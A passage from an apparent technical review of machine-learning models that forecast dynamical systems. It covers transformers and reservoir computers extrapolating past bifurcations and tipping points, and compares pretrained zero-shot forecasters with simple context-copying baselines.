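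| New period | True map | Transformer | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0000 | 2.9692 | 2.9880 |
| 4 | 3.4495 | 3.3927 | 3.4523 |
| 8 | 3.5441 | 3.4849 | 3.5573 |
| 16 | 3.5644 | 3.5049 | 3.5802 |
| 32 | 3.5688 | 3.5092 | 3.5851 |
| 64 | 3.5697 | 3.5101 | 3.5862 |
| 128 | 3.5699 | 3.5103 | 3.5864 |

The last three doublings of the transformer give a gap ratio of 4.6687, against 4.6691 for the true map at the same stage. (These calculations used extra numerical precision. At the network's normal precision, the last two doublings are too close together to resolve.)

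The locations of the doublings are less accurate than the ratio. The transformer's doublings occur at values of r up to 0.06 too low, so at r = 3.53, where the true population repeats every four steps, the network is already past the end of its doublings. Its first doubling falls inside the training range. Just below r = 3, the true population moves only a few per cent closer to its resting value at each step, so sequences of five or six steps contain little evidence of whether it is approaching that value at all. Two other networks, which differed only in their random numbers, had smaller errors in these locations.

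At r = 3.9 the true map is chaotic, but the trained network settles into a cycle of period 3. The true map's main period-3 window is at about r = 3.83 to 3.86. In the network, this window therefore occurs at too high an r, while the period doublings occur at too low an r, so a simple correction to r would not fix both.

Longer training did not steadily improve the rollouts. Between 6,000 and 10,000 updates, the squared one-step error beyond r = 3 fell from 0.0011 to 0.00024, but the Wasserstein distance between the true and generated long-run distributions rose from 0.030 to 0.087.

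### Narrower windows and shuffled labels

The researchers repeated the training with other ranges of r. The distances below are averages over three networks, and each doubling comes from a single network.

| Training data | First doubling | Verified doublings | Wasserstein distance beyond the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| r from 2 to 3 | 2.969 | 7 | 0.028 |
| r from 2.5 to 3 | 3.017 | 6 | 0.045 |
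| r from 2.9 to 3 | 2.988 | 6 | 0.036 |
| r from 2 to 2.5 | 2.930 | 6 | 0.097 |
| r from 2 to 3, labels shuffled | None | 0 | 0.19 |

The search for doublings was coarser for the other three windows, which may be why it stopped at the sixth. The window from 2 to 2.5 matters most, because its data end well short of the first doubling. The network still produced the doublings, but its long-run distributions were less accurate.

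In the last row, every training sequence was paired with the value of r from a different sequence. The doublings disappeared in all three networks, so whether a transformer of this kind produces them depends on what it learns about r.

### What the Feigenbaum ratio proves

The match with the Feigenbaum constant is weak evidence that the network learned the logistic map. Under mild conditions, any smooth map with a single hump has the same limiting ratio if the top of the hump is shaped like a parabola. A smooth network that learns roughly the right hump will usually have such a top. The ordinary network in the table, which has no attention, has different doubling points, but its ratio is still 4.6683.

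The researchers make the same point and tested it with the map 1 − μx⁴, whose flatter top gives a limiting ratio of about 7.28. They trained the transformer below the first doubling and looked for doublings at higher values of μ. It produced only one, and the hump it learned had a parabolic top. This was also a longer extrapolation, since training stopped below μ = 0.48 and testing went up to 1.7. Still, the result suggests that the success with the logistic map was partly due to its having a shape that smooth networks tend to learn anyway.

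### Why the training data were enough

The logistic map changes smoothly as r passes 3. Its hump gets slightly taller, and the slope at the fixed point passes through −1. Only the long-run behaviour changes abruptly, from settling on one value to alternating between two. A rollout computes that behaviour by applying the one-step rule repeatedly, so a model whose rule is nearly right on both sides of r = 3 will produce the period doubling even if its training data contained no examples of it.

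The one-step rule is also easy to extrapolate, because it is proportional to r. Write F_r(x) for the next state. Then

F₄(x) = 2F₃(x) − F₂(x)

for every x, so exact knowledge of the map at r = 2 and r = 3, together with the assumption that it is linear in r, gives the fully chaotic map at r = 4. For a window from 2.9 to 3 the corresponding formula is 11F₃ − 10F₂.₉, which could magnify errors much more.

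The random starting states also helped. They covered almost the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the training data included nearly all of the map's hump at every growth rate. At r = 4 the network therefore had to extrapolate in r but hardly at all in x. If the researchers had discarded the first steps and kept only settled populations, each recording would have repeated the value 1 − 1/r. A model that copied its last input would then have fitted the data perfectly but never produced a period doubling.

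The problem is favourable enough that even a simple regression does well. The researchers fitted polynomials in r and x to the same kind of data and chose third order based on validation error within the training range. Third-order polynomials include the true terms rx and rx². Beyond r = 3, their average Wasserstein distance was 0.0022, about the same as the distance between two samples from the true map and far below the transformer's 0.028.

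Linearity in r does not explain everything, because it was not built into the transformer. A network could fit the data for r between 2 and 3 and still curve sharply at higher values. The trained transformer curves only a little. Its rate of change with r is off by about a fifth of the true size on average, and its predictions of the next state stay within about 0.04 of the true map. It therefore learned a rule that is roughly linear in r, presumably because of the inductive bias of small, smooth networks. The same bias was not enough for the map 1 − μx⁴, which is also linear in its parameter.

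*Extrapolating learned dynamics across bifurcations based on generalized synchronization* applies the uniqueness of analytic functions, discussed earlier, to the control parameter of a reservoir computer. The argument holds only if the error is exactly zero over an interval of parameter values, and the study's comparison of distributions shows deviations farther into the extrapolated range.

### Following r through the network

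In this transformer, r can affect a prediction only through attention, since the other layers process each token separately. To find which attention layer carries this effect, the researchers ran the network twice on the same states, once with r and once with r + 0.25, and copied one attention layer's output from the second run into the first. In the network from the table of doublings, copying the second attention layer's output moved the prediction more than 99.999% of the way to the second run's, while copying the first layer's had almost no effect. In another network the first attention layer mattered more, so the relative importance of the layers depends on the training run.

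They also stopped the states from attending to r in the second layer at every step of a rollout. The Wasserstein distance rose from 0.035 to 0.61 and the period doublings disappeared. These experiments show where r enters the calculation, but not how the network multiplies it by x(1 − x), or whether it uses that form.

### The Lorenz and Hopf systems

The same study trained larger transformers on the Lorenz system, varying the parameters ρ and σ, whose standard values are 28 and 10. All training trajectories came from parameter pairs at which the motion comes to rest. The transformer correctly predicted whether the motion would come to rest for 593 of the 625 pairs on a grid around the standard values. At the standard values, its largest Lyapunov exponent was 1.04, compared with a true value of 0.90.

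The researchers chose this grid and this transformer after looking at results over a much wider range, so the figures show what is possible, not what is typical. On the wider grid, 358 parameter pairs had a periodic motion of the simplest type the researchers looked for. The transformer found 9 of these pairs, and the best of the four versions found 149.

A further control varied only ρ. Transformers trained on values below 13.9 never produced lasting motion between the two wings at ρ = 28 or 32, while one trained on values from 13.9 to 24.1 produced it in all eight trials. In this upper range, trajectories can wander chaotically between the wings for a long time before they come to rest. The training data therefore probably included temporary chaotic motion, much as the random starts gave the other network data on the logistic map's hump.

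The third system, a generalised Hopf system, rotates at constant speed while its distance a from the origin changes as

da/dt = a(μ₁ + μ₂a² − a⁴).

Every training trajectory spiralled into the origin. The transformer was then tested on 36 rollouts at nine other parameter pairs, including pairs where both the origin and a closed loop are attractors. It correctly predicted which of the two the motion would end on in every rollout. At μ₁ = −0.1 and μ₂ = 1, its loop had a radius of 0.948 instead of 0.942. Its transitions were again displaced. In its predictions for μ₂ = 1, the origin lost stability at μ₁ = −0.056 instead of at 0. Both systems are linear in their parameters, and the Hopf training states came from a disc as wide as the largest loop in the test range.

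### A food chain that collapses

The logistic map also has a collapse, at r = 4, exactly where the transformer's test range ended. At r = 4.01, the state 0.5 maps to 1.0025, then to −0.010 and −0.041, and then diverges to minus infinity. Any state in the gap between 0.475 and 0.525 escapes in this way. A trajectory can behave chaotically for about 30 steps, on average, before it lands in the gap. At r = 4.0001, the gap is ten times narrower and the average wait is about 300 steps. This bifurcation is called a boundary crisis, in which the chaotic attractor grows until it touches the border of its own basin and trajectories begin to escape. The transformer study could not have detected the collapse, because the researchers clipped every prediction to the interval from 0 to 1.

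Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026), in *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, tested transformers on crises of this kind. Their main example is a food chain with a resource R, consumers C and predators P:

dR/dt = R(1 − R/K) − aCR/(R + R₀),
dC/dt = aCR/(R + R₀) − mC − bPC/(C + C₀),
dP/dt = bPC/(C + C₀) − nP.

The control parameter K is the amount of resource the environment can support, and the other constants stay fixed. Below K = 0.99976, the three populations fluctuate chaotically forever. If the environment can support more resource than that, they fluctuate for a time and then the predators die out.

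Zhai and colleagues trained transformers and reservoir computers at K = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, with K as an extra input. They then raised K step by step past the critical value until the rollout collapsed or the search range ended, using 50 trained models of each kind and 20 starting segments per model. They ran the same test on a power grid and the Ikeda map (a model of laser light in a cavity), and a similar test on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky wave equation.

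| System | True critical value | Transformer: runs that collapsed | Transformer: critical value | Reservoir: runs that collapsed | Reservoir: critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food chain | 0.99976 | 38% | 1.150 | 100% | 0.99986 |
| Power grid | 2.98983 | 0.1% | 3.026 | 100% | 2.98983 |
| Ikeda map | 1.0027 | 0% | – | 100% | 1.0073 |
| Wave equation | 200.04 | 30% | 200.33 | 94% | 200.16 |

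Zhai and colleagues write that the transformers never predicted a collapse, but their own figures show that some did. In the food chain, however, the transformers that predicted a collapse placed it about 16 times as far beyond the training data as the true collapse. On the wave equation, those that predicted a collapse placed it nearly correctly. Training on 27 values of K instead of three did not help, nor did using smaller or larger transformers.

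The researchers also gave the food chain to two pretrained forecasters, Panda and Chronos-2. Panda predicted several cycles accurately on both sides of the critical value but could not sustain the chaotic motion or reliably detect the collapse. Chronos-2 did worse. Neither received K, so each had to forecast from the context alone, which is harder because a system that will collapse can look for a long time just like one that will fluctuate forever.

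### Reservoirs with a parameter input

Kong, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning prediction of critical transition and system collapse*, introduced the type of reservoir that succeeded here. It updates its internal state s by

s(t + Δt) = (1 − α)s(t) + α tanh[As(t) + Wu(t) + kw(p + p₀)],

where u is the state of the real system, p the control parameter, and A, W and w are fixed random weights. The last term gives every neuron a constant push that depends on p. One set of output weights has to work for all the training values of p, so the regression must find weights that suit the way the reservoir responds to p. To make a prediction, the user sets p to a new value and starts a rollout.

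The predicted critical value, averaged over 500 reservoirs trained at the same three values of K, was 0.9997 ± 0.0004. Kong and colleagues also found that the chaotic motion lasted an average of 1,350 time units in the reservoirs and 1,330 in the true system when K was 0.0002 beyond the critical value. They measured this distance from each system's own critical value, so the comparison leaves out the error in the predicted critical value. They warn that a single reservoir can be far off, and that errors grow as the training values move away from the transition.

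Other researchers have studied how a reservoir can collapse without being trained on a collapse. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* cites *Dynamical analysis of a parameter-aware reservoir computer* (2024) as finding that the trained reservoir itself undergoes a bifurcation near that of the real system. *Dynamics of reservoir computing for crises prediction* (Sisodia and Jalan, 2025) explains successful predictions of crises through the trained reservoir's fixed points.

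The estimated critical value also depends on how long the model is run, since collapse just past the transition can take a very long time. *RC Prediction* (2026), a software package for such reservoirs, therefore reports estimates for the Ikeda map at several maximum run lengths. It also shows that the true map has a narrow periodic window near 1.014 where collapse within 5,000 steps becomes less likely. One reservoir showed a similar drop in the likelihood of collapse near 1.022.

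### Why one transformer succeeded and the others failed

Zhai and colleagues suggest that the transformer fails because of its architecture. They argue that a reservoir is itself a dynamical system, whereas a transformer maps a finite window of past values to the next one and has no built-in representation of stability. But any next-step model becomes a dynamical system when its predictions are fed back as inputs. The small transformer, the ordinary network and the polynomial all followed the logistic map through its period doublings, even though none of them has an internal state like a reservoir's.

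The two transformer experiments differed in many other ways.

| | Logistic map | Food chain |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable parameters | 8,304 | Millions |
| Parameter values in training | Random, from 2 to 3 | Three, later 27 |
| Training sequences | Short, from random states | Long and chaotic |
| Past states available | One in the main test | Up to 512 |
| Form of the parameter input | A separate token | An extra number beside each state |
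| Transition tested | The attractor changes its period | The attractor disappears |

The difference may come from how strongly the parameter affects the next value. Linearity does not explain it, because the food-chain equations are linear in 1/K. Between r = 2 and r = 3, the logistic hump grows by half. Between K = 0.97 and K = 0.99, a single term in one food-chain equation changes by 2%, and the samples are only a fiftieth of a cycle apart, so K has very little effect on the next value. A network that sees 512 past values can also predict the next one well from the recent pattern while largely ignoring K. The food-chain transformers were trained with added noise and with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and both could further obscure K's small effect.

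The task is still possible, since the reservoirs succeeded with the same three values of K. They also forecast more accurately at the training values, with an average error of 0.002 over 250 steps, against 0.026 for the transformers. The researchers tuned the reservoirs separately for each system, including the strength of the parameter input, but used the same transformer settings for the food chain, the power grid and the Ikeda map. To find out which difference matters, someone would have to change one at a time, for example by training the small transformer on the food chain from random starting states. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* also calls for a matched comparison of the two forms of parameter input.

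### Three obstacles to crossing a tipping point

Both kinds of model above receive the control parameter during training. Another approach trains one network on many related systems and lets it infer what distinguishes them. Each system gets a small number of learned features, often just one, and the network's weights for that system are

θ = θ₀ + lθ₁,

where l is the feature and θ₀ and θ₁ are common to all systems. The learned feature often turns out to follow the true control parameter. In principle, a user could then extend l beyond the training range and obtain the dynamics there, but in practice such models usually needed new data from the other side of the transition.

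Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) identify three reasons in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*. Topological out-of-domain generalization means correctly predicting motion that no continuous change of coordinates can turn into the motion seen in training, such as a closed loop after training on resting points.

The first obstacle is that the feature can change every weight in the network, while a real control parameter usually affects very little of the system. In the Lorenz system, for example, ρ appears in only one of the Jacobian's nine entries. The training data poorly constrain the network's unnecessary changes, whose effect grows in proportion to the distance from the training range and can eventually cause a false bifurcation. The remedy is to penalise the size of the entries in θ₁ and restrict its rank, so that few independent changes remain.

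The second obstacle is that a single feature ties the position of a resting point to the rates of growth and decay around it. For example, the equation dz/dt = h − wz has a resting point at h/w and a decay rate of w. If h = h₀ + h₁l and w = w₀ + w₁l, the decay rate grows without limit as the feature l increases, but the resting point approaches h₁/w₁. In the Lorenz system, the entry in the Jacobian grows in proportion to ρ, while the resting points keep moving outwards as the square root of ρ − 1. Trede and colleagues prove that networks with one feature and the usual activation functions cannot match both kinds of growth far from the training range. They therefore split the feature in two. One part controls the weights that affect the Jacobian, and the other controls the constant terms that only shift the vector field.

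The third obstacle affects networks that predict the next sample instead of the rate of change. For dx/dt = px, the state after a step Δt is

e^(pΔt)x = (1 + pΔt + p²Δt²/2 + …)x,

which is not linear in p even though the equation is. A network whose weights are linear in the feature misses the squared term. That term is 0.005 when pΔt is 0.1 and 0.5 when pΔt is 1. Trede and colleagues have no remedy for this, but they derive a formula for how far the feature can move before the missing term exceeds a chosen tolerance. Neural ODEs avoid the problem.

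They tested the remedies on two systems. The Selkov model describes oscillations in the breakdown of sugar by cells:

dx/dt = −x + 0.1y + x²y,  dy/dt = b − 0.1y − x²y.

Its resting point is unstable for b between about 0.42 and 0.79, where the motion settles on a closed loop. The models trained on b from 0.8 to 1.1, where every trajectory comes to rest, and the test extended down to 0.3. The best models with split features predicted both the start of the oscillation and its end at lower b. Models with one feature, or with two features that both acted on all the weights, did much worse.

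For the Lorenz system, training used 16 values of ρ from 5 to 22.5, and the test went up to 35. A neural ODE with the penalty and the rank restriction reproduced the chaotic attractor far beyond the training range, while the same network without them failed at the onset of chaos. The effect of splitting the feature depended on the system. On the Selkov model, it brought nearly all the gain. On the Lorenz system, splitting alone did not stop the model from diverging, and combining the two remedies gave the lowest error. *Bifurcations from Weight Space* (2026) compared two other models, JEPAWG and PHLieNet, beyond their training range and found that their performance also depended on the system. JEPAWG did better where a closed loop kept changing its size, but on the Lorenz system it lost a stable resting point that PHLieNet preserved.

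The successes of Trede and colleagues depend on the same favourable conditions as those of the small transformer. Both of their test systems are linear in the control parameter, and both training sets include the approach to the resting point from random starting states. They chose short Selkov trajectories to capture this approach.

They describe their method as working without explicit knowledge of the control parameters, but this is true only of the training. To predict the motion at a new value of b or ρ, they fitted a curve from the known training values to the learned features and extended it. Someone who doesn't know which constant is drifting, or how fast, would have to extrapolate the features some other way, which these experiments did not test.

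## Pretrained forecasters on 135 chaotic systems: copying from the context

Nearly every model so far learned from recordings of the system it had to predict. A pretrained forecaster gets only a context, usually a few hundred or a few thousand recent values from that system. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting because the forecaster was not trained on the new system.

Chronos, a forecaster that handles binned values much as a language model handles words, often just copies what followed a similar stretch earlier in the context, as the copying baseline from the first section does. A good zero-shot forecast of a chaotic system may therefore come from copying rather than from inferring something about the rule of motion. *Context Parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) turns the copying strategy into an explicit algorithm, which outperformed the leading pretrained forecasters.

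### The dysts collection

The test systems came from dysts, a collection of 135 chaotic systems from the published literature, in fields from neuroscience to astrophysics. Each system, such as the Lorenz system, is a set of differential equations with three to six variables. The systems run at very different speeds, so the collection lists each one's largest Lyapunov exponent. Zhang and Gilpin sampled every system at 30 points per Lyapunov time.

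A context of 512 points then covers about 17 Lyapunov times, and a forecast of 300 points covers ten. For the Lorenz system, the context lasts about 19 time units, or about 25 loops around the attractor's wings. This scaling measures error growth in the same unit of time for every system, but some systems are still harder to forecast than others. Some are close to periodic, and some have attractors of higher dimension, which matters a great deal for copying.

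### How context parroting works

The algorithm has four steps.

1. Take the last D values of the context, for example the last five or ten.
2. Compare them with every earlier stretch of D values, using the ordinary Euclidean distance. Skip the stretches right at the end, which would overlap with the one being matched.
3. Pick the stretch with the smallest distance.
4. Copy the values that followed it. If the copy reaches the end of the context, go back to the start of the copied part and repeat it.

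Suppose the best match ends at point 200 of 512. The forecast can then copy the 312 points that follow, which is enough for 300 steps. If the match ends at point 450, only 62 points follow, so the forecast repeats them almost five times.

The algorithm matches several values because, as explained in the first section, they can substitute for unrecorded variables. The exact choice of D made little difference. Forecasting methods from the late 1980s and 1990 already searched a recording for similar states, though they usually combined several matches.

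Language models contain circuits, called induction heads, that do something similar. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, an induction head predicts B when A appears again. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that this is why models trained only on text can often forecast time series without further training.

### The comparison

Zhang and Gilpin compared copying with six pretrained forecasters: Chronos, its faster variant Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Time-MoE, Moirai and DynaMix. The first five have between 11 million and 500 million parameters. DynaMix, described later in this section, is far smaller. For each system, they drew 20 random contexts of 512 points and forecast the next 300 points, one variable at a time.

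Copying had the lowest forecast error and the lowest state-space divergence. The table gives the averages for copying and four of the forecasters.

| Method | Valid prediction time, in Lyapunov times | Squared error at one Lyapunov time | State-space divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 2.15 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Chronos | 1.68 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| TimesFM | 1.07 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Time-MoE | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
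| Chronos-Bolt | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Copying also needed about a millionth as much computation as Chronos. With 10% noise in the data, copying had a smaller lead, scoring 1.04 Lyapunov times against 0.89 for Chronos and TimesFM.

The study's main error measure favours copying. It divides each error by the combined size of the true and predicted values. Since the researchers shifted every series to have a mean of zero, a forecast that always predicts the mean gets the worst possible score. But copying also did best on squared and absolute error, so the result doesn't depend on this measure.

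Copying also did well on a simulated turbulent wake, heartbeat recordings, a network of 28 electronic circuits and a simulated group of 23 coupled oscillators. It was among the best three methods on every task and every measure. On the circuits, its average error over 50 steps was 0.083, against 0.111 for Chronos and 0.425 for DynaMix. On the wake, Moirai and Time-MoE were slightly better.

Chronos beat copying when the context was short. Zhang and Gilpin think this is because Chronos can also continue a local trend, which works better when the context contains no close match. So at least one pretrained forecaster can do more than copy. However, the version of Chronos they tested can't use more than 512 points of context, while copying kept improving with longer contexts.

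### Why some forecasts go flat

TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt shared another failure. Their forecasts underestimated the oscillations and often settled quickly at the mean of the series.

Training on squared error encourages this. Suppose that, given the context, the next value is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 0, which is certain to be wrong. Further ahead, the possible futures of a chaotic system spread over the whole attractor, and the best forecast by this measure is the mean. Zhang and Gilpin point out that TimesFM and Time-MoE were trained on squared error. Chronos instead learns a probability for each bin of values, so it can give half the probability to each value and then pick one, which keeps the oscillation going.

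A flat forecast is therefore a sensible way to keep squared error low once the future is unpredictable. But these forecasters already did worse than copying at one Lyapunov time, when the context still contained enough information for a much better forecast.

### Why a longer context helps

The performance of copying depends on how close the best match is. Suppose the L states in the context are scattered over an attractor of width R and dimension d. A ball of radius ε around the present state contains about L(ε/R)^d of them. The nearest one lies roughly where this number reaches one, so its distance is

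ε ≈ R L^(−1/d).

On a two-dimensional attractor, quadrupling the context halves the distance to the nearest match. Zhang and Gilpin confirmed that the one-step error of copying falls as a power of the context length L. The measured exponents also followed 1/d across the collection, where d is the attractor's dimension, with a rank correlation of about 0.85.

The chaos then magnifies the gap between the copied stretch and the true future, which grows as εe^(λt). If the forecast fails when the gap reaches Δ, it lasts for a time

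t ≈ (1/λ) × [(ln L)/d − ln(R/Δ)].

For the Lorenz system, d is about 2.06. With 512 points, the nearest match is about 5% of the attractor's width away, and this gap grows to half the width after about 2.3 Lyapunov times. That is close to the average measured across the whole collection, but the formula ignores constant factors, so the agreement is partly luck.

Doubling the context extends the forecast by (ln 2)/2.06, or about a third of a Lyapunov time. Extending it by a full Lyapunov time takes nearly eight times as much context, or 22,000 times as much on an attractor of dimension 10. Someone who had the Lorenz equations and knew the present state to a millionth of the attractor's width could forecast for about 13 Lyapunov times. Copying would need more than two trillion points of context to forecast that far.

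The sampling rate had a larger effect than this formula suggests. With 10 points per Lyapunov time instead of 30, the same 512 points cover three times as much of the motion, and the average valid prediction time rose from 2.15 to 4.70. By the formula, tripling L would add only about half a Lyapunov time for an attractor of dimension two. A few nearly periodic systems may be raising the average, since copying can forecast them for a very long time.

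In earlier work, researchers gave language models numerical series from dynamical systems and found that the one-step error fell as a power of the context length. Copying produces the same power law, so this finding doesn't show whether the models were gradually working out the rule of motion or only copying from the context.

### The copied forecast is a loop

Durstewitz and colleagues object that copying gives the wrong long-run behaviour for any chaotic system, because it ends in a repeating loop. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026) prove this in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*. A copied forecast can only contain states from the context, of which there are at most L, and each state determines the next. The forecast must therefore revisit a state within L steps and repeat from then on.

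Copying also lacks sensitivity to the starting state. If two slightly different states have the same nearest match, copying gives them the same future, so the difference vanishes in one step. Hemmer and colleagues put the copying rule's largest Lyapunov exponent at minus infinity, while Zhang and Gilpin put it at zero, the value for periodic motion, so the rule isn't chaotic by either account.

Zhang and Gilpin accept that the forecast is periodic but argue that this matters less than it seems. The loop consists of real data, so an exponent estimated from a finite stretch of it can be positive. A longer context also allows a longer loop, and they show that the loop's averages approach the true ones as the context length goes to infinity.

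Both arguments are correct, but the second has a serious limitation. The statistics of a copied forecast come entirely from the context, so a user who wanted to know how often the system visits each region could just count the visits there. A long rollout is only worth having if it gives better statistics than the context does.

### DynaMix and Panda

Two teams have trained forecasters entirely on simulated dynamical systems, with different aims. In *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025) wanted correct long-run behaviour. Their model, DynaMix, combines ten small recurrent networks. At every step, another network compares the current state with the context to set the weight of each of the ten. DynaMix has about 10,000 parameters. They trained it on only 34 systems, all with three variables, using sparse teacher forcing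 at intervals of ten steps.

They tested it on 54 other systems from the dysts collection, with contexts of 2,000 points and rollouts of 10,000. Its long-run errors were clearly lower than those of every other pretrained forecaster they tested, and it matched the best of them over the first ten steps. On the Lorenz system, the largest Lyapunov exponent estimated from its output was 0.96, against 0.87 for the true series. The estimate for Chronos was 0.02, because Chronos was repeating part of the context. When the true motion was periodic, both forecasters reproduced it.

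Hemmer and Durstewitz give two further reasons why other forecasters fail in the long run. Most forecast each variable separately, although the variables of a dynamical system drive one another, and their training rewards only short-term accuracy. DynaMix isn't always better, though. Its error was about half that of Chronos on soil temperature but more than twice that of Chronos on hourly road traffic. It also had difficulty with series that mix very slow and very fast changes.

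In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) aimed for short-term accuracy and used far more systems. They started from 129 known chaotic systems, altered their constants at random and joined them in pairs so that one system drove the other. They then ran a series of tests to remove any new systems that weren't chaotic, which left about 20,000 for training. For testing, they set aside 20 of the original systems and built 9,300 new ones from them, so no test system was closely related to a training system. Panda has 21 million parameters and exchanges information between the variables as well as over time.

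Panda forecast the unseen systems more accurately than Chronos, TimesFM, Time-MoE and DynaMix. Its error fell steadily as the researchers replaced many runs of a few training systems with single runs of many systems, keeping the total amount of data fixed. Copying from the context doesn't require such variety, so this is some evidence that Panda learned something that carries over between systems.

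Panda's advantage faded in longer rollouts. Lai and colleagues compared it with a small version of Chronos, further trained on the same chaotic systems. Over 512 points, Panda's average state-space divergence was 3.93, against 4.72 for Chronos. At 2,048 points the two were level, and at 3,584 Chronos was slightly ahead, at 6.05 to Panda's 6.39. These gaps are small compared with the variation between systems, but the researchers also saw why the trend occurs. Panda eventually regresses to the mean, while Chronos keeps copying.

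### Why the rankings differ

In 2026, Durstewitz and colleagues repeated the long-run comparison with Panda and several versions of Chronos, including the newer Chronos-2. They concluded that DynaMix was the only pretrained forecaster that reproduced attractors correctly. Zhang and Gilpin had found that simple copying beat DynaMix, but the two groups set up their main tests quite differently.

| | Zhang and Gilpin | Hemmer and Durstewitz |
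|---|---|---|
| Systems | 135 | 54 |
| Context, in points | 512 | 2,000 |
| Forecast, in points | 300 | 10,000 |
| Variables | One at a time | All together |
| Distribution of states | Bell curve around each point | 27,000 boxes |

The forecasts are often too short to show the looping. If the best match is equally likely to be anywhere in a 512-point context, about two in five 300-point forecasts end before repeating anything. With a context of 2,000 points and a rollout of 10,000, every copied forecast completes its loop at least five times. Forecasting one variable at a time also put DynaMix at a disadvantage, because its networks were trained on systems with all three variables present.

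Rollout length doesn't fully explain the results, since Zhang and Gilpin also ran forecasts of 9,488 points. Across the collection, the correlation between the forecasts' estimated fractal dimensions and the true values was 0.72 for copying, 0.52 for DynaMix and 0.12 for Chronos. DynaMix had the highest correlation for the largest Lyapunov exponent, at 0.47 compared with 0.34 for copying.

How the distribution is measured probably matters too. A forecast copied from a context of 2,000 points has at most 2,000 different states, so it can enter at most that many of the 27,000 boxes, however long it runs. The true trajectory of 10,000 points can enter many more, and each of those that the forecast misses adds heavily to the divergence. Using bell curves instead of boxes fills the gaps between the copied states, so the same forecast gets a much better score.

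The power-spectrum distance errs in the other direction. A loop of 1,000 steps has power only at isolated frequencies, which are ten frequency steps apart in the spectrum of a 10,000-step rollout. Hemmer and Durstewitz smooth the spectra with a bell curve of width 20, presumably also in frequency steps. That would merge the peaks into a continuous band much like that of a chaotic system.

Hemmer and colleagues' results support this explanation. They ran a simple form of copying on the same 54 systems as DynaMix, with all variables present. Copying had a higher state-space divergence than DynaMix (5.00 against 3.83), but a lower power-spectrum distance (0.06 against 0.17) and about half the error over the first ten steps. So which method is better depends on the measure, even under identical conditions.

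### A forecaster with one constant

The main aim of that study was to find out how little of DynaMix is necessary. Hemmer and colleagues simplified it piece by piece, checking the performance as they went, and arrived at a formula they call DynaBase:

zₜ₊₁ = cₛ₊₁ + α(zₜ − cₛ).

Here z is the forecast state, cₛ is the state in the context closest to zₜ, and cₛ₊₁ is the state that followed cₛ. The formula adds α times the current offset, zₜ − cₛ, to cₛ₊₁. If α = 0, the forecast copies cₛ₊₁. If α = 1, the forecast keeps a constant offset from the recorded stretch. If α > 1, it moves away from that stretch until another recorded state becomes the nearest, and the resulting motion is chaotic if it stays bounded.

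The researchers chose α for each system in two ways, by minimising either the one-step error or the state-space divergence of a long rollout. The table compares the results with those of other methods on the 54 systems. The last column gives the average error over ten steps divided by the average change between neighbouring samples.

| Method | D_stsp | D_H | Error over ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
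| DynaBase, α chosen for long rollouts | 1.76 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| DynaBase, α chosen for one-step error | 4.34 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Copying the successor of the nearest state | 5.00 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Averaging the successors of three near states | 9.73 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Linear fit to nearby states | 2.25 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| DynaMix | 3.83 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Reservoir computer, trained on the context | 1.33 | 0.08 | 0.86 |

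The first two rows have the same short-term error and the same power-spectrum distance, but their dynamics differ. Minimising the one-step error gave a typical α of 0.96, which pulls the forecast back towards the recording, as copying does. Choosing α for long rollouts gave 1.009, which lets nearby forecasts separate. The exponents estimated from the rollouts had a correlation of 0.90 with the true ones when α was chosen for long rollouts, and 0.18 when it was chosen to minimise the one-step error.

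The first row has an advantage because the researchers tuned α on the same measure they report. When they tuned it on the Wasserstein distance instead, the divergence was 2.16, still well below DynaMix's. They also estimated a single α of 1.006 from 30 separate systems and used it for all 54 test systems. Even without tuning for each system, this version performed about as well as models trained on each one.

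That success reflects the benchmark as much as the formula. All 54 systems are chaotic, so a forecaster that always produces chaos is never wrong about the type of motion. The best value of α was 1 for a periodic Lorenz motion and 0 for a motion that repeats a few discrete points.

DynaBase also has the wrong dynamics away from the recording. In the Lorenz system, the true equations pull a state slightly off the attractor's wings back almost at once. With α = 1.01 and samples 0.02 time units apart, DynaBase's formula instead enlarges any offset by 64% within one unit of time, unless another recorded state becomes the nearest. A rule can evidently score well on long-run statistics even if it makes these offsets grow when they should shrink.

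### What a benchmark needs

Zhang and Gilpin write that a pretrained forecaster that can't beat copying has arguably failed to learn the physics of the system. But beating copying doesn't show that a forecaster has learned the physics, since DynaBase does it with one constant and a recording. A benchmark meant to detect a learned rule has to test forecasters on something that isn't in the context.

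The easiest improvement is to use longer rollouts, many times the length of the context, and to check them directly for repetition, since smoothing can hide a loop. The tester should also score the context itself against the true long-run distribution, because a forecaster adds nothing if its rollout is no closer to that distribution than the context was. The test systems should include some that are periodic and some that come to rest, so that a forecaster isn't rewarded for always producing chaos. The training data should contain no close variants of the test systems. Hemmer and Durstewitz point out that Panda's training data included variations of their test systems, which gave it an unfair advantage in their comparison, though it still did worse than DynaMix in the long run.

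A more demanding test starts the forecast from a state away from those in the context. Hemmer and colleagues tried this with the Selkov model of sugar breakdown, using a context that covers only its closed loop. If the forecast starts off the loop, copying jumps straight to the recorded states, whereas the true motion approaches the loop gradually. With α = 1, the forecast never approaches the loop. Choosing α from one additional short run gave a better but still imperfect match. DynaMix handled such starts without additional data in the Selkov model and two other oscillators, but Hemmer and Durstewitz illustrate this with individual trajectories and give no overall score. The test is harder to run on forecasters like Chronos, which can only continue from the last value of the context. For those, the tester would have to disturb the system and include the first few values after the disturbance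 in the context.

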